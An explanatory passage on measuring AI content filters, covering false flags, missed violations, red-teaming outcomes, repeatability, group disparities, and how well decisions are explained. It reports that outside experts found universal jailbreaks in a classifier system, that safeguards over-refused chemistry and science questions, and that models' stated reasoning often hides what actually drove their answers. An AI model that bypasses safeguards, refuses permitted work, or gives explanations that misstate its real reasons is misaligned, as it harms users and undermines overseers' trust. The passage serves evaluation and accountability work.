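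To justify a ban without a second test, the filter could wrongly flag at most 10 of the 10 million exchanges, a false positive rate of one in a million. A confirmatory test is a more realistic way to close the gap. The strength of its evidence is its likelihood ratio, the share of real violations it confirms divided by the share of false alarms it confirms. The first filter's flags have odds of 90 to 5,000 of being right, and a ban needs odds of 9 to 1, so the ratio must be at least

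$$\frac{9}{90/5{,}000}=500$$

A test that confirms 95% of real violations must therefore confirm at most 0.19% of the false alarms, or nine or ten of the 5,000. The second classifier in the earlier example confirmed 95% of real violations and 2% of false alarms, a ratio of only 47.5. Here, fewer than half of the flags it confirmed would be correct.

A company can check whether a confirmatory test is this good by running it on the first filter's false alarms. By the rule of three, it needs about 1,600 of them, with the test confirming none, and this example supplies 5,000. Ordinary permitted messages wouldn't work, because they would be much too easy for the test to clear.

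### One user and a thousand messages

Rates per message also understate how often a regular user meets an error. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so each message is another chance of a false flag. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 permitted messages to a filter with a 0.05% false positive rate has a probability of at least one false flag of

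$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000}\approx 39\%$$

But real errors probably cluster on people whose ordinary work resembles prohibited use. Suppose all of the filter's errors fall on 1% of its users, who each send as many messages as the average user. If their false positive rate is 5%, each can expect about 50 false flags in 1,000 messages, yet the average rate across all users is still 0.05%. A company that banned people after three flags would ban almost all of that 1%.

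Published figures suggest that filter interventions are strongly clustered by subject and user. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry-related questions. Fewer than 5% of sessions with Fable 5 involved a switch to another model at launch, but *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests that triggered its safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's estimate that the hidden safeguard on AI development, which it soon dropped, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests. Some of these interventions were deliberate, but wrong flags probably cluster in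 the same way.

A company should also measure errors per user by reporting the share of active users who get at least one false flag in a month and the number of false flags that the worst-affected 1% get. The second figure would have let Fable 5's developer identify the affected biologists immediately.

### Finding misses

Misses are much harder to count than wrong flags because companies rarely review items that the filter let through, and user appeals can reveal only wrong flags. *Bielik Guard* used human labels only for texts that at least one classifier had flagged, and it acknowledges that it therefore can't report what share of harmful texts its filter catches.

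Simple random sampling doesn't help much when violations are rare. In the example above, 10 harmful exchanges are among the nearly 10 million that the filter passed. A random sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including one. If labellers find none, the upper limit on harmful exchanges is 0.03% of the unflagged traffic, or about 3,000. Since the filter caught only 90, its miss rate could be as high as 97%.

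It is better to sample most heavily just below the threshold, where the filter was nearly suspicious enough to flag. The company divides the unflagged items into bands by score and labels a larger share of the high bands than of the low ones. If band *k* contains $N_k$ items, and labellers find $x_k$ violations among the $n_k$ they check, the estimated number of misses is

$$\sum_k N_k\,\frac{x_k}{n_k}$$

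Two-stage filters are an obvious place to start measuring errors. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage sent 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic. So in every 10 million queries, the first stage flagged about 545,000 that the system then allowed.

This method finds violations that the filter scored fairly high but did not flag. It can miss disguised requests that score very low, because the sample is thinnest in the lowest band and the rule of three gives a limit too high to be useful there. The result is therefore best treated as a minimum. However, if labellers wrongly mark 1 permitted item in 1,000 as prohibited, 10,000 unflagged items will produce about ten spurious misses, so someone has to recheck every apparent miss.

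A company can also check the filter against cases found without it, such as those from other users' reports or investigations into known offenders. If investigators find 50 violations and the filter flagged 45 of them, that suggests a miss rate of about 10%. The true rate will be higher if investigators and the filter overlook the same kinds of violation.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, describe software that reads a classifier's internal activity and estimates the probability that each decision is wrong under the company's own policy. On two benchmarks, it caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed. Sandoval and Topcu use it to correct decisions and to detect when traffic has changed, but a company could also use it to choose which unflagged items to label first. Because the estimates come from the classifier's own activity, they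 may share its blind spots, so some purely random sampling is still necessary.

### What red-teaming can establish

Ordinary traffic contains few skilled attackers, so companies pay people to try to get past the filter. The results apply only to those people, the methods they tried and the time they had.

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the 183 active participants in a private programme found no universal jailbreak in the prototype filter. The company then opened a public demonstration of a filter for chemical weapons questions. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Unlike a real attacker, participants quickly learned whether an answer was good enough, but they also had to stop after a week.

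For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues report an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming and about 198,000 attempts. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. The older design had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The observed rate was therefore about 5 per million attempts for the new system and 19 for the old one, but the new rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single weakness. Its exact upper confidence limit is about 24 per million, above the rate observed for the old system. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time.

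Attackers learn, share methods and give up, so even this calculation is wrong to treat their attempts as random draws from a fixed population. Paid participants made 569,000 attempts against an intermediate design without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme then found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. However many attempts the paid participants made, they would not have been representative of these experts.

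Block rates for known techniques also call for caution. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic acknowledges that the change also increased false flags on routine coding.

Red-teaming is most useful when it finds a flaw. During the 2025 programme, one jailbreak that seemed universal turned out to depend on a software error, which let the system briefly keep sending text after the classifier had flagged it.

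### What formal verification can certify

Some researchers want proofs that don't depend on who attacks. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove that a classifier will flag everything in a defined region of harmful content. They couldn't define such a region in terms of words, since changing one word may change the meaning completely. Instead they used the list of numbers, *x*, by which the classifier represents a text just before its final step. That step computes a score

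$$f(x)=\sigma\left(\sum_i w_i x_i+b\right)$$

where the weights $w_i$ and the constant *b* are fixed and σ is a function that always rises. They drew a box around the representations of 10,000 known toxic texts, so that each number $x_i$ lies between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$. The lowest score in the box is then at one corner:

$$f_{\min}=\sigma\left(\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\,w_i u_i)+b\right)$$

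If $f_{\min}$ is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box, including points that nobody has tested.

All three classifiers failed, whether the researchers used one large box or several small ones. This is less striking than it sounds, because some of the 10,000 toxic texts already scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, and running the classifiers on those texts would have revealed the same misses without the boxes. A box may also contain points that no real text could produce.

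A milder test measured how much of the bell-shaped distributions fitted to the toxic examples lay above the threshold. The share was 90% for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama 3.1 and 55% for one based on BERT, an older language model. Lowering the threshold raised the BERT classifier's share to 100%, but it then wrongly flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts in an ordinary test. In the same test, the Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic texts and wrongly flagged three harmless ones, so a share of 80% does not imply that a classifier misses 20% of toxic texts.

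The proof covers only the classifier's final step. It can't show that a new or disguised harmful text will have a representation inside the region, and Kezins and colleagues note that kinds of harm absent from the examples get no certificate. It also doesn't measure false positives, so a classifier that flagged everything would pass the test perfectly. The method may be most useful as a quick check after retraining, when a company wants to know whether its existing harmful examples are still safely above the threshold.

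## Checking that results are consistent across runs, versions and groups of users

An error rate describes one version of a filter on one set of test items. In use, the filter runs on other servers and is updated, and many users write in languages that appear in few of the test items. In PCAST's terms, a filter is repeatable if the same version gives the same result for the same item every time, and reproducible if the result also holds on different servers, with different software, or when another team runs the test.

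### Why identical messages can get different answers

A list of blocked words always gives the same result for the same message, but many newer filters are language models, which can answer the same message differently each time. One cause is that most language models are designed to choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting the temperature to zero turns this randomness off, but *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) notes that even this doesn't guarantee identical output.

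The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. On most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation may be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't choose which batch their message is in. Whether a filter refuses a borderline message may therefore depend on how busy the server is.

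*Same Request, Different Answer* sent every request alone, so that requests processed at the same time could not affect each other, and found that reusing stored work from earlier requests could still change the output. It also cites a study in which changing only the software that runs a model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points, so error rates measured on one set-up may not apply to another.

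Rounding affects a decision only when the decision is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the probabilities that models assigned to words on several kinds of chip. The variation between chips was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Engineers can force the additions into a fixed order, though this can slow the server. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed exact repeatability slowed every other request in its batch and cut the server's output by 56%. A company could accept that slowdown for the few decisions that might lead to a ban. But a fixed order only ensures that a borderline item gets the same answer each time, and that answer may be just as arbitrary as before.

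### How often the answer changes

Most published measurements concern judges, language models that grade the output of other models. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), general-purpose models used as judges changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts when they graded the same safety cases again. A rival system called Jev changed 1.0% of its verdicts on one task and none on another, but it held up 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9–17% for the general-purpose models. Similarly, in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the more consistent of two small judges agreed less with human ratings.

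*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that a judge changed its verdict on 3 to 7 of 100 responses whose text was exactly the same across runs. In a wider set of repeated runs, where the responses could also vary, up to 28 of 100 verdicts changed, yet the overall attack success rate typically moved by only two points. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so comparing the totals from two runs misses most of these changes.

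Judges are less stable when the question is vaguer. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three models gave conversations the same quality rating on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Rating quality is probably harder to do consistently than deciding whether a message asks for a bomb recipe, and applying a broad harassment rule may be closer to rating quality.

### Measuring repeatability

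The test needs no labels, because it compares the filter only with itself:

1. Draw items at random from production traffic, and add extra ones that score just above or below the threshold.
2. Run each item several times, at different hours and on all the kinds of server in use.
3. Record the final decision as well as the score.
4. Report how often two runs disagree, with a separate figure for borderline items.

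If the filter flags an item on a share *q* of runs, two runs disagree with probability

$$2q(1-q)$$

The chance that two runs disagree on an item is 50% if the filter flags it half the time, and zero if the filter always or never flags it. A separate figure for borderline items matters because they are rare. Suppose that the filter's decisions change between runs 30% of the time for 200 of 10,000 items, and 0.1% of the time for the rest. The average is 0.7%, which hides the much higher rate for the 200 items.

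Two runs per item are enough to estimate an average over thousands of items, but they give little information about any single item. A filter that passes an item ten times out of ten might still flag it on up to 26% of runs. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which studies software that recommends actions for students, runs each case ten times and counts how often the later actions differ from the first.

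Inconsistency also helps attackers, who can send a refused request again. If a filter catches a dangerous request on 90% of runs, someone who sends it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once. For dangerous subjects, a company should therefore measure the miss rate over repeated attempts.

A ban shouldn't rest on a single run, since the verdict can vary by chance. Taking a majority vote over several runs helps, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges needed 11 runs on average for the majority to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. That many runs is practical for bans, but not for every message. Voting reduces only random error, so it won't correct a mistake that the filter makes on every run.

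### Rewording the same request

A filter can pass the repeatability test and still react to details that shouldn't matter. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 14 judge models on picking the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on both test sets, but when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it reversed 19% of its verdicts on one set and 37% on the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed 3.5% and 2%.

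For a safety filter, the equivalent test rewrites each item in several ways without changing its meaning. Spelling, punctuation and clause order are safe to vary. Synonyms need more care. "What dose of paracetamol is dangerous?" and "How much paracetamol is too much?" are close enough, but "How much paracetamol would kill someone?" may suggest a different purpose. People who haven't seen the filter's decisions should confirm that every version deserves the same label. The company can then report the share of permitted items with at least one flagged version, which may be several times the ordinary false positive rate.

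The text around a query can affect a filter's decision as much as the query's wording. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests this by giving filters the same harmful query with and without documents like those a search tool would add, and counting how often the decision changes. Anthropic's checks cover files and search results as well as the user's own words, so filters like these need this test too.

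### What a change does to earlier validation

An update can make a system better in one respect and worse in another. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers fell from 7.4% to 4.1% on one of the test sets in *Reliability without Validity*, while repeatability fell slightly. A company therefore can't assume that a newer model keeps the old one's error rates, but it seldom has to start again from nothing:

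| Change | What still holds | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Labels and scores | Recount the errors, and label more items if the threshold is lower |
| Model or its instructions | Labels | Rerun every item, then confirm on a fresh sample |
| Policy | Labels the new rule doesn't affect | Relabel the other items and recount |
| Servers or the software that runs the model | Labels | Rerun a sample and compare decisions |
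| Action that follows a flag | The filter's error rates | Decide again how much proof the action needs, and test the whole process |

Each new version of a filter needs testing on a fresh sample because developers who keep the version that scores best on a familiar test are partly selecting for chance results. A change to the model a filter protects can also count as a change to the filter. For example, the first stage of Anthropic's 2026 system uses the protected model's internal activity, so it would need retesting with each new model.

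A company can reduce the labelling needed to compare two versions by running both on the same 10,000 items and having labellers check only those on which the versions disagree. Where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those items don't affect the difference between their error rates. If the new version wrongly flags 30 of the disputed items and the old one wrongly flagged 10, the update has added a net 20 wrong flags. Estimating the error rate itself still requires a random sample. The company should first run the old version twice on these items, since a filter that changes 1% of its decisions from run to run would produce about 100 disagreements without any update.

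Makers of medical software face the same problem. They generally have to apply to the FDA again when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. Reapplying each time would be slow for a product that is retrained often. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) therefore lets a maker get specified changes approved in advance as part of a plan. In the 2024 text reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, the plan consists of the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Changes that the plan covers need no new application, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

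A plan for the overdose filter described earlier might read:

The planned changes to the filter are monthly retraining on new examples under rule 4.2 and thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8. Before each release, the developer runs the new version on 30,000 fresh permitted messages in English and 30,000 in Spanish. The developer releases it only if it wrongly flags no more than eight messages in each language and misses no more known violations than the current version. New slang may increase wrong flags on teenagers' messages, so the developer restores the previous version if flags rise by more than a fifth in a day. Any other change, including adding a third language or using flags to suspend accounts, needs a full validation.

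The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. No one reviews such plans for safety filters, but a company can at least write its plan before it sees any results.

The company should do some retesting even when it changes nothing, because its users change. A shift in the daily number of flags is a useful warning. If a million exchanges a day normally produce 500 flags, chance alone will usually move that number by no more than about 45, so a day with 600 flags needs an explanation.

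### Discord's wrongful bans

Discord expected its image matcher to make mistakes and relied on staff to catch them, but the bug described earlier banned accounts instead. Windows Central quotes Discord's count of about 8,200 banned accounts from May 2026 to early July, and another 200 over one weekend. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that one user described being permanently suspended for alleged child sexual abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot.

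Discord's design required a human decision for every ban, so the right number to monitor was the count of bans made without one. That count should have been zero, and an alarm could have gone off at the first such ban. The overall false positive rate was a less useful measure, because the bug banned about 0.004% of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, which would be an excellent rate by the standards of most filter tests. Discord took about two months to find the bug and said it should have caught it sooner.

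Finding out what happened to the accounts would have required testing the whole process, not just the image matcher. A tester has to use a test account to upload a harmless picture that the matcher is known to get wrong, such as a chessboard, because ordinary holiday photos would never trigger the faulty step. The tester then has to follow the account through the review and after the reviewer clears the picture, since the same bug stopped the bans from lifting automatically.

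### How an average hides a group

An overall false positive rate of *f* guarantees only that a group sending a share *w* of all permitted messages has a rate no higher than *f/w*. For example, an overall rate of 0.2% allows a rate of up to 10% for a language that makes up 2% of permitted messages.

A random sample won't settle the matter unless it is very large. Of 6,000 random messages, only about 120 would be in that language, and even if the filter wrongly flagged none of them, its rate for the language could be 2.5%. The company has to sample each group separately, and each needs as many items as the whole filter would need to meet the same limit. Showing that two groups differ can take far more. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs roughly:

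| False positive rates to tell apart | Permitted items per group |
|---|---:|
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 47,000 |

A company that compares 20 groups with the average can expect about one to look different by chance, so it should repeat the test on any that do.

Guard models, which are language models sold or released as filters, have performed poorly in many languages in recent tests. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested five systems on hateful messages that avoid obvious slurs and on harmless messages written for contrast. No system kept both its false positive rate and its miss rate below 20% in any language. One classifier flagged 39–62% of the harmless messages, depending on the language. These were deliberately hard cases, so error rates in ordinary use should be much lower. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global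 Languages* (2026) compared the built-in safeguards of AI models and found them only slightly weaker outside English, with the gap varying by type of harm.

Pooled results can make coverage look broader than it is. English items made up 45% of *Exstill*'s six-language comparison, and its Portuguese results came from only two of 21 benchmarks. A filter may also have a low false positive rate in a language because it can barely process that language and flags almost nothing. *BabelSafe* (2026) therefore highlights low false positive rates only for models that catch at least half of the unsafe items.

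A filter can score text as less safe merely because it uses a non-Latin script, which can cause false flags. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data built to prevent this. A company can check for the problem by translating the same harmless messages into several languages and comparing the scores, provided that native speakers confirm the translations.

Software can detect a message's language fairly easily, but companies seldom know a user's dialect or profession, and published error rates for these groups are much rarer than error rates by language. Guessing a user's dialect or profession from their messages would be intrusive and often wrong. A better method is to recruit consenting nurses, chemists or speakers of a dialect and test the filter on messages they would normally send.

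### The UK test of police face-matching software

The British government paid for a test of this kind on software that police use to search about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested version 5.5 of a program from the company Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who had stated their own ethnicity and gender, and a database of about 180,000 police images, balanced by ethnicity and gender. In 3,914 searches the person wasn't in the database, so any match was false:

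| Match threshold | Correct matches found | False positives, everyone | Black women | White women |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for White subjects. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so there was a large difference between Black men and Black women that is not visible in the split by ethnicity. The people at risk are those in the database whom the software wrongly offers as candidates, and they usually belong to the same group as the person in the search photograph.

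The gap is well established, but its size is uncertain. The rate for White subjects is so low that it probably reflects false matches for a single volunteer, so the ratio between groups could easily have been very different. The rate for Black women, based on 60 volunteers, has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. This is about twice what it would be if calculated from the number of searches alone, because errors cluster on particular faces, much as a filter's errors cluster on particular users.

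Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of fewer leads, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches must have been false, but nobody has published how many were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches, though the test photographs were mostly better than those the police use.

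The safeguard in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) was human review, which required both a trained operator and an investigator to check every possible match and look for other evidence before anyone acted. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some investigators hadn't made enough further enquiries and some didn't know a match was only intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). As at Discord, the safeguard worked less well in practice than intended, and the laboratory's test of the software couldn't have shown that.

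An outdated version may have caused part of the problem. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* pointed out that the police were using software from 2020, while Cognitec had reached version 5.9. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, at suitable thresholds, the new algorithm found every correct match and made no false matches in any group.

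### Should false positive rates be equal?

Equal false positive rates mean that a person who has done nothing wrong runs the same risk of a flag whatever group they belong to. This is appealing because the prevalence of violations in a group depends on what other people do. But when prevalence differs, equal error rates don't make flags equally reliable. Suppose that prohibited items make up 2% of one group's messages and 1% of another's, and that the filter has a 10% miss rate for both:

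| False positive rate for both groups | Flags correct, 2% group | Flags correct, 1% group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 27% | 15% |
| 0.2% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% |

At 0.2%, a company that requires 90% certainty could ban members of the first group based on a flag, but not members of the second. Flags would be equally reliable only if the second group's false positive rate were about half the first's. When prevalence differs between groups, no filter that makes mistakes can equalise the false positive rate, the miss rate and the reliability of flags together.

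Requiring equality between groups can also make a filter worse for everyone. In the face-matching test, the false positive rate for Black women was about five times that for White women at a threshold of 0.70 and about 100 times at 0.80. Choosing the threshold with the smaller ratio would mean using 0.70, where 72% of searches for Black women produced a false match, compared with 10% at 0.80.

The National Physical Laboratory avoids this by asking only for "broadly equivalent" outcomes. It accepts a system if the groups don't differ, if the differences aren't statistically significant, or if they make no practical difference to the people affected. The third test is sensible, but the second is easier to pass with a small sample. At a threshold of 0.85, false positives affected 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for White women, yet the laboratory judged the variation between groups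 not statistically significant. A company that tested only 50 messages in each language could get almost any filter accepted this way.

It works better to set a maximum rate for each group and require the upper confidence limit for that group's rate to be below it. Small samples then make the limit harder to meet, and the company can't comply by making the filter worse for groups with lower rates. For bans, the company should also require a minimum share of correct flags in each group. A 90% minimum would mean a false positive rate of no more than about 0.2% for the first group in the example and 0.1% for the second. The company has to estimate how common violations are in each group from labelled random samples, because a filter that flags a group too often will make violations in that group look more common than they are.

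Groups can all stay below a maximum rate and still differ widely, and a group with ten times the average rate deserves an explanation even if it passes. Often the company can fix the cause, such as too few harmless examples in one language. Until it does, a separate threshold for that language is easy to defend, since it corrects a known fault in the scores. Separate thresholds by ethnicity or religion would be much harder to justify, because the company would have to find out or guess these traits and then treat identical messages differently.

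## Explaining decisions and keeping records

A filter with low error rates can still be wrong about a particular user, and the user can't prove the mistake from those rates. New Jersey's courts have faced the same problem with the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine they accept as scientifically reliable. In *State v. Kuropchak* (2015), the state's Supreme Court held that a lower court should not have admitted one driver's result. The police had checked the machine with a test solution from one batch, but the certificate in evidence was for another, so the prosecution lacked the records to show that the machine was working properly, though it may have been.

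A black-box study can show that a method usually works, but finding out whether it failed this time takes facts about the case. Suppose a platform suspends a crime novelist over a line of dialogue. If the notice mentions only "a violation of our policy on violence", she can do little except protest. She could answer this one:

> We have suspended your account until 7 April. On 7 March you wrote "I'll be waiting outside the school on Friday". We read this as a threat against real people (rule 7.1), because nothing in the conversation suggested fiction. Our filter flagged the message, and a member of staff also judged it to be a threat. If you reply by 21 March to contest this, a different member of staff will decide.

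The novelist can reply that the line comes from chapter nine, which she had uploaded an hour earlier, and that the reviewer evidently didn't see the file.

### What users, reviewers and auditors need

The notice would not be enough for the second member of staff, and neither of them needs everything that an auditor does:

| Audience | What they need | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The rule, the content, the action, whether a machine decided, and how to contest it | Point out a wrong fact or an innocent explanation |
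| Reviewer | The whole conversation and any files, the score and threshold, the filter version, and how earlier flags ended | Decide the case again |
| Auditor | A log of every input, version, setting and action | Rerun the decision and find other users with the same problem |

The reviewer should read the conversation before looking at the score, for the same reason that labellers shouldn't know what the filter decided.

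A log for auditors has to include all of the filter's input, which may be search results or stored memory as well as the user's message. It also has to include the filter's instructions, the policy in force that day, and the software and type of server the filter ran on. Even with all of this, the rounding effects described earlier may change the result for a borderline message in a rerun, so the log should also include the original score.

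Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes a test for decision records. A reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. In one invented case, a system flags a change to a clinical trial under a rule that covers only changes made after enrolment began. The record shows that enrolment began after the change, so anyone who reapplies the rule will see the mistake.

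Software can't do much of the checking that decision records need. Brandes found that a standard format check accepted a record whose 19 fields for explaining the decision were all empty. When he changed a split vote in a record to a unanimous one, the record still passed all his automatic checks. Only a comparison with a log that the decision-maker didn't write would expose the change. In a survey he cites, some practitioners described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records.

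Discord could have caught its unreviewed bans by matching each ban in the account system to a decision in the reviewers' log.

### Statements of reasons under Article 17

In Europe, the law already requires something like the novelist's notice. Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to hosting services, which store content that users provide. When a service restricts someone's content or account, it must tell them:

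- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether automated means played a part
- which law or contract term the content breaks, and why
- how to seek redress

The article clearly applies when a platform removes a post or closes an account. It is much less clear whether the article applies when a chatbot refuses a question, because a refusal doesn't remove anything the user has stored.

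The reasons must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the Act sets no benchmark for this, which leaves companies to decide how specific to be. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights group, argued in a complaint against Facebook that a statement must identify the specific content and give enough facts for the user to judge what remedies are available.

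Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them in November 2026. Brandes examined 25, each from a different platform. All 25 named the platform and described the restriction, but one platform had filled in the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". In 18, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. Most of the 18 only restated the rule or its category, described the process, or named no rule. On a stricter reading, 24 of the 25 fell short. The exception was a notice that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use.

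The sample is tiny, and a language model coded it before Brandes checked it, so the exact share means little. But *Towards More Granular Reasoning* cites earlier research that similarly found that most platform submissions cite only a breach of terms. None of Brandes's 25 statements explained how to appeal, but the public form has no field for this, so the users themselves may well have been told.

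Statements about automation may also be unreliable. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated actions in the database.

### Whether explanations reflect the real cause

A company that wants to give better reasons at scale will probably generate them automatically. One method is feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of a message contributed to the score. In its simplest form, the software deletes one word at a time and scores what is left. If *s(x)* is the score of the whole message and $x_{-i}$ is the message without word *i*, the word's contribution is

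$$a_i=s(x)-s(x_{-i})$$

Measuring a word's contribution by how much the score drops when it is deleted can go wrong when two words have the same effect. Suppose a message containing both "lethal" and "fatal" scores 0.9, and still scores 0.9 if either word is deleted, but drops to 0.1 without both. This method gives each word a contribution of zero. A common remedy, the Shapley value, averages each word's effect over every order of deletion. The first deletion changes nothing and the second lowers the score by 0.8, so each word gets 0.4. Either method may also produce broken sentences unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the scores for those sentences may mean little.

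Attribution is at least based on the filter's actual behaviour, and it is useful to reviewers and engineers. But users can't tell from a highlighted word which rule applied or why an exception didn't.

A language model can write a fuller explanation, called a rationale, but it may sound right and have little to do with the decision. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, studied filters that judge pictures and text together. They looked for rationales that mention things not in the picture, and for rationales that describe the picture correctly but misjudge its danger. Either fault would matter to a user whose photograph was wrongly flagged. These errors were widespread, and neither larger models nor more accurate ones consistently made fewer. The researchers' training method reduced the errors substantially while keeping the filter's accuracy competitive.

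Accuracy tests don't catch made-up rationales, because a filter can give one and still reach the right verdict. *ConsisGuard* (2026) criticizes researchers for still scoring filters that write rationales mainly on their final decisions. Writing a rationale may not affect the verdict much. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier that writes no reasoning performed about as well as a far larger model that does. Readings of a reasoning filter's internal activity were on the harmful side at all three points checked and barely changed as the filter wrote.

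Most of the direct evidence on causes comes from general-purpose models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint's influence. The share that did ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Young also cites a 2025 study that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

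The more worrying result for users is that a simple keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the model's working notes but only 28.6% of its final answers. A company that sends users only the final text may therefore leave out the most informative part. These were exam questions, though, and three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

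Rationales can also stress facts that made little difference to the decision. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), researchers changed one fact at a time in decisions about deployment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned an increased probability in 92–97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Such rationales aren't necessarily misleading, since a careful judge may note a point and find it too weak to matter. The researchers also found a more serious problem in rationales that omitted a fact that had changed the decision.

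A company can run the same kind of test on its own explanations by removing or altering the content that a rationale cites and running the filter again. If the flag remains, the rationale was at best incomplete. A related test should remove an internal cause and check that the explanation changes too. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) applied this test to a system that names the facial movements behind an emotion. When the researchers switched off a movement inside the model, a text generator trained to name the active movements stopped naming it only 6% of the time.

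A reason can still be useful to the user if nobody can prove that it caused the flag, provided the company has to stand by it. As Brandes explains, American courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and the agency may elaborate on those grounds later but can't add new ones. If a platform suspends the novelist for threatening real people, and the people turn out to be fictional, the suspension should end. The platform shouldn't be able to keep it by relabeling the line as hate speech. This rule would tempt companies to give vague reasons that nobody can disprove, so it works only if they must also be specific.

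### Source code and trade secrets

A defendant who disputes that the software works as its maker says may ask to see its source code, the instructions that programmers wrote. Makers usually object that the code is a trade secret.

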